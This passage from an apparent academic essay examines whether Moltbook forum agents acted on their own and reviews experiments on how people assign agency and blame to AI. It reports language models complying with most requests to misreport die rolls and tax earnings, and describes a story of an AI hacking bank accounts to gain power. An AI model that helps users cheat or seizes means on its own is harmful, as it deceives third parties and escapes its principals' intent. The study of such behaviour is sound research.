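The extended version of the study covers 226,938 posts from 27 January to 10 February. Li used the times of posts but not comments, because an agent may comment immediately when another agent mentions it, whatever its schedule. Of the 55,932 authors, 9,838 had the five posts needed to get a score. Of these, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% above 1.0.

If the inference is sound, human prompting was several times as common as autonomous posting among the more active accounts. But Li had no posts of known origin on which to test the method, and therefore recommends controlled experiments. Wilson and colleagues' set-up would suit such an experiment well, since a researcher could prompt some agents by hand, let others run on their timers, and check whether the coefficient distinguished the two groups.

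### What regular and irregular timing can show

A low coefficient is evidence of a schedule, not of goals that the agent set for itself. A script that posts a weather forecast every morning would score close to 0, and so would an agent whose owner had dictated thirty posts in advance and set a timer to release them. Li also acknowledges that a careful operator could send prompts at regular intervals.

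A high coefficient is no better as proof of a human. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts only when something on the forum seems worth answering. If the chance of this is the same on every visit, call it p, then over a long record:

Expected coefficient = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts on every visit scores 0. One that posts on three visits in four scores 0.5, the edge of Li's autonomous band, and one that posts on half its visits scores 0.71. An agent that is selective about when to post is therefore rated less autonomous than one that posts every time, although Chai and Railton would count selecting a behaviour as one of an agent's capacities.

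This kind of selectivity can't raise the expected score above 1.0, but posting in bursts can. An agent that wakes every four hours and publishes three posts, one minute apart, scores about 1.4 even if its owner never intervenes. That is well inside the range Li treats as human.

Many real accounts seem to have worked in bursts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest accounts still active in March had irregular timing. The typical gap between their posts or comments was under four minutes. One account made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of about a hundredth of a second, which is too fast for a person to do by hand. The comparison with Li isn't exact, because Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and called anything above 0.7 irregular. Still, their findings show that very uneven timing is compatible with full automation.

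Lewis, a philosopher, reverses the method and looks for accounts that posted too fast to be human. On the forum's first night, Dominus published a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one. Such speed rules out a person typing into the comment box, and Lewis takes it to rule out human puppeteering too. But it is weak evidence about who wanted the comments posted. An owner could tell her agent to comment on every new thread, and the software could then submit a dozen finished comments at once.

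The share of regular authors also depends on the time span, and ranged from 9.2% to 47.9% when Li calculated it over shorter periods. A long record is more likely to contain a day when the computer was off, and new accounts have had less time to be irregular.

Li's first analysis offered some independent support for the method. A language model scored 91,792 posts for signs of human involvement, such as advertising or announcing that a task was complete. The average score rose from 0.057 among the most regular authors to 0.118 among the least regular. But in the extended study, content markers had no significant association with timing (Cramér's V was 0.04, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1). Li now describes timing and content as separate dimensions of human influence, which is reasonable, since an agent may advertise on a timer and an owner may prompt a thoughtful post. However,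 the remaining support for the method comes mainly from one event.

### The shutdown

After the security failure, Moltbook went offline and cancelled every agent's access key, so owners had to log their agents in again. Li expected the accounts that people prompted by hand to return first, because their owners would notice the outage sooner. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had coefficients above 1.0, compared with 36.9% overall.

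The 36.9% baseline differs from the 54.8% in the same study because it comes from an older sample. In Li's first analysis, 2,877 of 7,807 authors scored above 1.0. That sample covered a shorter period and required only three posts per author, and Li kept its baseline when the sample grew. Compared with 54.8%, the early returners' 87.7% would be 33 percentage points above average instead of 51, though a fair comparison would also require recalculating the 87.7%.

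The reasoning also has a gap, because every agent needed a human to log it in, including those that had run on a timer for days. An early return is therefore a sign of an attentive owner, who may write the agent's posts or may just enjoy watching what it does.

The arithmetic may also be flawed. If an agent posted exactly every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after it, with 68 hours of silence between, its coefficient would be 1.94, and Li's categories would make it an irregular, human-prompted account. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the gap that the shutdown caused. If that gap stayed in, any agent that posted on both sides of the shutdown would tend to look human-prompted. Agents that posted only before or only after it would not be affected, and they are part of the overall average. This could account for much of the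 difference between early returners and everyone else.

The length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li gives it as 44 hours, but the description of the method has it running from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is about 68 hours. Elsewhere, Li says the forum went offline on 1 February, which would fit 44 hours. That date also agrees better with the account from Wiz, whose researchers first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 on 31 January. Either way, the forum should have been closed all day on 2 February, but Li counts 101 comments that day from the four script-driven accounts, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February. The closure may have been only partial.

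The spike coincided with the largest group of agents that never posted again. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to a wave of short-lived sign-ups. The cancelled keys could explain it equally well, since an agent whose owner didn't log in would have stopped posting at about that time, even if its conversations had been lively.

### Where the viral episodes began

Li searched for the first appearance of six themes that had made headlines, then looked up the timing of the account responsible.

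| Theme | Timing of the first author | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Very irregular | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Very irregular | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | Dependent on human effort |
| "My human" | Too few posts to classify | Suggested by the forum's instructions |
| Secret languages | Too few posts to classify | Undecided |

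None of the six began with a clearly regular account. Li regards this as the study's most consequential finding, but it would be quite likely by chance. Only four of the first authors had a score, and 15.3% of all scored authors were regular, so four scored authors picked at random would include no regular one about half the time.

Being the earliest post on a theme is also weak evidence that a post prompted the later ones. Li found the earliest post on each theme by keyword, and the consciousness list included "awareness" and "existence". The earliest match, at 19:25 on 28 January, discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Dominus posted its question about experience 69 minutes later, and nothing suggests that it was answering the earlier post. Language models readily take up the subject of consciousness, so two agents can arrive at it separately.

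Li also judges from style. The consciousness post seemed to Li too sophisticated for an agent, and the founding of the "Church of Molt", with its 63 vacant seats for prophets, seemed too playful. Neither argument is convincing, because language models routinely connect quantum computing to neuroscience in a few confident paragraphs, and they can be playful when asked to be or when a persona file describes them that way.

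The most useful evidence comes from after the restart, when posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.14% in the first analysis, and more than sevenfold in the extended study. Li infers that this theme depended on people to keep it going. But use of "my human", the agents' phrase for their owners, also fell, from 17.2% of posts to 7.0%. Li thinks this happened because the shutdown interrupted suggestions from Moltbook's own instruction file to tell the forum about something "you helped your human with today". Li therefore treats similar declines as evidence of human prompting in one case and of platform design in the other. Both explanations are plausible, but hostile posts may also have just been a fashion of the first weekend.

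The evidence of human involvement is better for some of the most famous screenshots. Li reports that Stewart traced several of them to people's marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the forum. In those cases an investigator could name the person or show that the post was missing, which timing statistics cannot do.

Li also claims that human influence halves with every 0.65 steps down a chain of replies, or 0.58 in the extended study. These figures measure how message length changes down the chain. In the first analysis, threads that Li attributed to human prompting began with posts averaging 108 words, and replies two levels down averaged 19, compared with 113 and 22 in threads attributed to autonomous agents. Replies are shorter than posts on most forums. A shorter reply can still do exactly what the person behind the first post wanted, and anyone planting an instruction in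 a post would write it to get such a reply.

### What other studies of the forum add

The datasets differ more than one would expect of copies of the same public site.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments collected | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, extended version | 27 January to 10 February | 226,938 | 447,043 | 55,932 |
| Lewis | 27 January to 8 February | 290,251 | 1,836,711 | about 39,700 |
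| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | 120,811 who posted |

Lewis used a public archive that another researcher had compiled. It has more posts than Li's collection but covers a shorter period. Li aimed to gather every post, so at least one of the counts must be wrong, and neither dataset is reliable enough to support conclusions that depend on small differences.

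The studies agree that agents seldom held conversations. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a rate of 3.3%. Comparable figures for people are between 20% and 60%. On Moltbook, 91.4% of authors whose posts drew comments never commented in their own threads. An agent that wanted to defend a view about selves would presumably come back to see who had disagreed, so most of these accounts showed no sign of such a goal.

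This may be due as much to the checklist as to the agents. Upvoting was rare until Moltbook made it an explicit step, and following up one's own threads might have become more common in the same way. Zerhoudi and colleagues also cite the small overlap in vocabulary between comments and posts, about 3% at most, as evidence that comments weren't real responses. That evidence seems weak, because a comment can respond to a post while sharing hardly any of its words, as the remark about a woman who loses her diary might. Their other test is more convincing. A program trained to recognise arguments classified 64.6% of comments as neither supporting nor disagreeing with the posts above them.

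*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found something closer to adaptation. Agents posted more after one of their posts had received many upvotes, and their new posts moved away from their declared personas. This resembles the experiment that Kenton and colleagues propose, in which an agent changes its behaviour when the consequences change. But nobody controlled the upvotes, and the agents' owners could see them too. An owner who sees that a post is popular may well tell her agent to write another, which would produce the same record.

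*MoltNet* also found that agents matched their declared personas only weakly, and the more they interacted, the weaker the match. This need not conflict with Wilson and colleagues' finding that the persona file mattered most, because the persona an agent declares in public may be largely unrelated to the file on its owner's computer.

Several researchers have been careful not to assume that every account they studied was an independent AI agent. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that one author posted 6,384 times in fifteen days, about once every three and a half minutes, which suggests automation. It still limits its conclusions to text that appears agent-written, because nobody had verified that the accounts were non-human. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one person may control several agents and that some people may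 be imitating them.

### Fiction and its effects

Even if a Moltbook post came from a timer and a model, with no human prompt, it may have been only a story. Simon Willison called Moltbook's content "complete slop" and, according to TechRadar, thought the agents were replaying science fiction from their training data. On this view, the forum was interactive fiction written by thousands of agents, and an agent that complained about its owner was no more aggrieved than a character in a novel.

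Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* asks whether the agents' posts had real causes and real effects, leaving aside whether the agents meant what they wrote. If an agent posts that it hates its life because its human makes it work on a cryptocurrency site, one can check whether it has been working on such a site without settling whether it can hate anything. Asking about causes and effects is better than asking whether a post is real or roleplay, because a post can be roleplay and still have both.

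Lewis argues that some posts had real causes. Before Moltbook opened, the companies had finished training the models then in use, and no updated model appeared until 5 February, so until then no agent could have learned about the forum in training. Agents that wrote accurately about Moltbook in those first days must have been drawing on what they had just read. Dominus's statement that its memory resets each session and survives only in files is also a fair description of OpenClaw.

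The argument counts against the idea that agents only recited old stories. It doesn't show that they had much insight into themselves, though, because OpenClaw puts a description of the agent's memory and tools into the prompt on every run. The argument also doesn't cover posts about an agent's day. For example, an agent called Carlotta wrote that it spent its days "weaving solutions" as a devoted assistant, but only its owner could check whether it had done any work.

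The posts' effects outside the forum are harder to find. Lewis uses the term "autoreflection" for a system that identifies itself as operating in an environment that acts on it, describes its own workings or limits, draws conclusions about its state from this, and incorporates the results into itself. The posts can provide evidence of the first three of these, but evidence of the fourth would be in the agent's files or later behaviour. Lewis describes agents that proposed vetting skills and authenticating memories with a method modelled on Islamic scholarship, in which a saying comes with a record of who transmitted it. If an agent read this proposal and then refused to install a skill of unknown origin, the post had an effect outside the forum. An enthusiastic reply alone would not be evidence against critics who call the posts fiction.

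Some messages and posts do connect to accounts outside the site. Wiz found private messages containing credentials for other services, including keys to OpenAI's models. A working key gives access to a service even if the character sharing it is fictional. But Wiz describes the keys both as shared between agents and as shared by users, so it is unclear who decided to send them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 cryptocurrency addresses in the posts, of which 3,529 had a history of transactions. Money had moved through those accounts, though not necessarily because of agents' posts.

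The clearest effects on agents came from Moltbook's instruction file. Tens of thousands of agents changed their habits when the forum rewrote it. It is not known whether an ordinary post could do the same. Someone who runs several agents could test this by posting about an odd but harmless habit, such as beginning every note with the day's weather, and letting only half of the agents read the post. If the habit then appeared only in the notes of the agents that had read it, the post would have changed what they did outside the forum. The habit would still be the experimenter's idea, however. To show an effect that started with an agent, the habit would have to come from a post that no human had asked for.

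## When people attribute agency to AI systems

Some readers of the same Moltbook posts thought they were watching independent agents, while others thought they were watching puppets. On Coeckelbergh's account, reactions like these determine whether an AI agent has virtual agency. Psychologists can measure such reactions by asking people to rate AI systems, assign them blame or give them work. The results show whether people see the systems as agents, but not whether they are right to do so. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, think that some AI systems are social agents, but they consider common-sense judgements of agency too vague and too easily misled to determine which. They expect companies to build products that exploit these weaknesses in people's judgement.

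### Planning without feeling

Much of this research uses a method from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007). They asked people to compare 13 characters in pairs, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. One survey asked which character in each pair was better able to feel pain, for example, and another asked about self-control. The answers from 2,399 completed surveys fell along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience covered capacities such as hunger, fear, pain and joy, while agency covered self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought.

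Agency accounted for only 8% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 88% for experience, but it was closely tied to blame. When two characters had both caused a death, people thought the one with more agency deserved more punishment (a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.22 for experience). Experience was more closely tied to how much people would hate to harm a character. These correlations are based on 13 characters, only one of which was a machine, so they are weak evidence about how people judge machines.

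In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 people to rate the agency and experience of 14 real AI systems and 12 other things, from a plate to an adult human. The participants resembled the US population in age, sex and ethnicity, and each rated about half of the list from 0 to 100. The agency questions were "To what extent can this entity make plans and work towards goals?" and a similar one about self-control. The experience questions were about physical or emotional pain and pleasure.

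The AI systems' average agency scores ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. A rock scored 4 and an adult human 94. AgentGPT was the system most like the forum agent. The survey described it as carrying out tasks autonomously and breaking instructions into subtasks. Participants rated its agency about the same as a chicken's and slightly higher than ChatGPT's.

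Experience scores were lower, between 5 and 17, and ChatGPT scored the same as a rock. But Ladak and colleagues cite an earlier representative survey in which 10% of Americans believed that ChatGPT was sentient and 20% believed that some existing AI was. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) also reports that around 20% of US adults think sentient AI already exists.

Participants were more willing to treat the systems as moral agents than one would expect from the agency scores. Tesla's Full Self-Driving car scored 55 for moral agency, about the same as a chimpanzee, and ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat. These results don't clearly refute Coeckelbergh's view in 2009 that machines were unlikely to look like moral agents any time soon, because half of the score came from the question "How morally wrong would it be for this entity to harm a person?" Someone could give a high answer for a car and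 mean only that the injury would be terrible. The other half, about deserving to be held responsible, is closer to what Coeckelbergh had in mind.

Participants also saw only a picture and two sentences about each system. Ladak and colleagues mention a study in which ratings of ChatGPT rose on both dimensions after people saw its answers to three short prompts. Someone who has just read a sharp reply about memory and the self might therefore rate the forum agent well above a chicken.

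### Who chose the goal and who chose the means

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people judge a particular act by an AI once they know what a human asked for. Surveys about AI systems in general can't show this. The study used a story in which an AI hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. About 160 participants from Britain and the United States each read one of three versions, then rated the human and the AI from 0 to 100 for blame, causal contribution and ability to foresee the outcome.

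| What the human asked for | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| Make money | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| Neither; the AI wanted power and decided that it needed money | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |

The effect size is the average difference between each participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

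Blame for the AI rose by 26 points when the human stopped specifying the means, but it didn't rise further when the human also stopped specifying the goal. These participants seem to have cared mainly about who thought of the hacking, whereas philosophers who argue about borrowed goals treat the origin of the end goal as crucial. If the participants judged the forum agent in the same way, they would see about as much agency in a reply its owner had assigned as in one she had never thought of.

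The comparison is flawed, though, because the human who specified the means had asked for a crime, while the one who specified only a goal had asked for something innocent. Participants may have been responding to the human's guilt rather than to how detailed the instruction was. A better test would include a user who dictates a detailed but harmless method that goes wrong. Oddly, a human who had asked for neither the money nor the hacking still got 49 points of blame. Perhaps participants thought that anyone who uses such a system should monitor it.

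In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told a human to hack the accounts. A human who carried out this order got about 87 points of blame, compared with 47 for an AI that had carried out the same order from a human. People evidently expect a human to refuse a criminal order more than they expect an AI to. This counts against comparing the forum agent with a clerk who follows her manager's instructions, at least as a description of how most people think.

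People may also blame an AI less than its human colleague when nobody knows which of them made a mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, each with 296 to 602 participants, about a two-member team in a bank's loan department. The team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story gave no reason to suspect either member. Participants assigned a human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when the teammate was another human (effect sizes 0.24 to 0.71). The difference appeared even when participants imagined being the human themselves.

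Nyilasy and colleagues trace this effect to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as working within limits set by other people, so they attributed the discretion to the human. Their beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the result. The explanation is less secure than the effect, because the researchers measured perceived autonomy but did not vary it, and they did not register their plans in advance. The explanation fits the hacking story, in which the AI got most of the blame once it had plainly chosen the means itself.

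None of these experiments asked people to judge AI agents that interact with one another. The closest is a version of the hacking story in which a language model interprets the request and directs a separate tool, step by step, to break into the accounts. When the human had asked only for money, splitting the AI in two lowered the human's blame from 50 points to 28. The tool received 79 points and the language model 70. If longer chains of agents have the same effect, onlookers might place little blame on an owner whose agent prompted another agent to do damage. But the language model and the tool were parts of one system with one user, unlike two agents on a forum with different owners.

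### Leaving the cheating to a machine

The people in these experiments were judging stories. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) put paid participants in the owner's position. Their 13 experiments examined what people ask machines to do and whether the machines do it.

The first experiment had 597 American participants. Each saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported, whatever the die had shown. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. Participants in one group reported the rolls on their own. The other groups had to leave the reporting to a machine, and each instructed it in a different way.

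| How participants gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| No machine; they reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each roll, such as "if 1, report 1" | about 75% |
| They chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine on | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The odds of cheating were more than 12 times as high with the examples and the dial as with the rules and self-reporting. Another 801 people took part in a version where delegating was optional. About half of those who had the option used it, and they were about as dishonest as the people who had no choice.

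Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Someone who writes the rule "if 1, report 6" has spelled out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit has only expressed a preference. This explanation is plausible, but when the researchers asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions, they found no clear pattern in the answers.

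The dial probably exaggerates the difference. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it carelessly would have been classed as honest about 14% of the time, close to the observed rate. The main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of these categories, but careless settings would have raised those numbers too. Self-reporting may also look unusually honest because the rolls appeared on a screen, and people cheat less in this version of the task than when they roll a real die in private. Carelessness is less likely to explain the quarter of participants who wrote dishonest rules, since writing one takes some deliberate effort.

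The machine behind the dial was hardly an agent. It picked rolls at random and changed them until the total reached a target that depended on the dial. A gap between what people ask for and what gets done seems to be enough for them to delegate cheating, even to something that has no mind of its own and doesn't plan. An instruction to "win every argument" in a persona file leaves a similar gap, as does a request to "make money". In the hacking story, onlookers blamed the human least when the request was vague. Vague instructions may therefore make people more willing to cheat and others less likely to blame them for it, though nobody has tested the two effects together.

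#### Whether the machine refuses

In a later experiment, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human and once for a language model. By their own account, the participants asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they asked for no more cheating from the model than from the human. The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, and later gave the requests for full cheating to three other models. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of those requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Many of the people refused and reported honestly, although this lost them money.

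The researchers repeated the test with taxes. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings for a 35% tax that would go to the Red Cross. This time they asked for slightly more cheating from the model than from a human, wanting the model to declare 83% of their income on average and the human 85%. The models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, people complied with 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating.

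The human participants were clearly able to refuse, as Castelfranchi's idea of goal adoption requires. The models refused less often, but even without an added warning they refused a good share of the tax requests, presumably because of their training. Warnings reduced cheating further. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instruction. The same wording worked less well in the system prompt, where OpenClaw puts both its safety reminder and the persona file. All four models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to the agents people were running in 2026.

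Köbis and colleagues point out that these tasks also had no social component. Each machine worked for one person and never interacted with another machine. They leave the study of groups of people and machines to future research.

### Saying that a machine decided

A participant who agrees that an AI "chose" to hack a bank may only be using a figure of speech, just as people say that a car refuses to start without thinking that it has a will. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) lists kinds of phrases that invite this ambiguity, such as "the model thinks", "the model wants" and "the model sets its sights on". Researchers often use such language in their own materials. The third version of the hacking story states that the AI sets its own goal, so participants who agreed that it did may have been following the story rather than expressing a view about AI.

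*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* explains that people expect machines to plan and carry out tasks, so attributing this kind of agency to a machine rarely conflicts with regarding it as a machine. Attributing feelings to it does conflict with that view. Someone could therefore give the forum agent a high agency score for working towards goals and still think of it as a complex machine.

Some attributions of agency to AI are hard to dismiss as figures of speech. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to some harm, such as a fake kidnapping that relied on a cloned voice. The jurors first learned to look for carelessness, causation and foreseeability. They then divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system, and 36% assigned some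 to the AI.

The researchers next told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. If "the AI was at fault" had been shorthand for "the company was at fault", the AI's share should have gone to the company. Jurors often gave some of it to the user or the victim instead. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the figure was calculated. That range is too wide to show how common the pattern is, but it suggests that some jurors had meant the AI and not the company. Still, nearly two thirds of the jurors gave the AI no fault when it was on the list.

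Attributing agency or feeling to a bot can also affect what people do with their money. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* reports experiments in which people played economic games with bots that were described as having different degrees of agency and feeling. Participants trusted a bot more if it seemed to have more agency, and were more generous to it if it seemed to have more feeling. If these attributions were only figures of speech, we would not expect them to change how people use their money, although people may trust a bot to play well simply because they think it is competent.

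Researchers could separate literal from figurative answers by asking for predictions. If someone says that the forum agent wants to defend its view of selves, researchers could ask what it will do if a moderator locks the thread. Someone who meant the claim literally should expect the agent to raise the argument elsewhere, while someone who was speaking loosely may expect nothing in particular.

### Knowing about the people behind the agent

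Respondents' answers also depend on which humans they know were involved. Carro and Lagnado expanded the hacking story to include a developer who had either skipped the safety tests or released the AI after finding out that it could attack banks. Participants considered the developer a major cause. Ratings of the user fell, most clearly when the user had asked only for money, but ratings of the AI hardly changed.

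It would be risky to conclude from the story that people would still see an agent on the forum after learning about its owner. The developer in the story had allowed the hacking but hadn't suggested it, so only the AI had thought of it. A persona file, by contrast, can supply the substance of a reply as well as permission to make it. Someone who reads "blunt and fond of philosophy" in the file may decide that the owner thought of the reply, or at least of that kind of reply.

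An experiment could settle this by showing everybody the same thread about memory and selves. Some participants would see only the thread, some would also see the persona file and the timer's message, and some would also see a message in which the owner dictated the reply. All of them would answer the agency questions from Ladak and colleagues. Indirect instruction would do little to reduce virtual agency if people who saw the file gave about the same ratings as people who saw only the thread, and a great deal if their ratings were as low as those of people who saw the dictated message. The researchers could also vary whether the agent replies to a post by a human or by another AI agent. They should test owners separately, because an owner may experience a personalised agent's acts as her own, as *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield* predicts.
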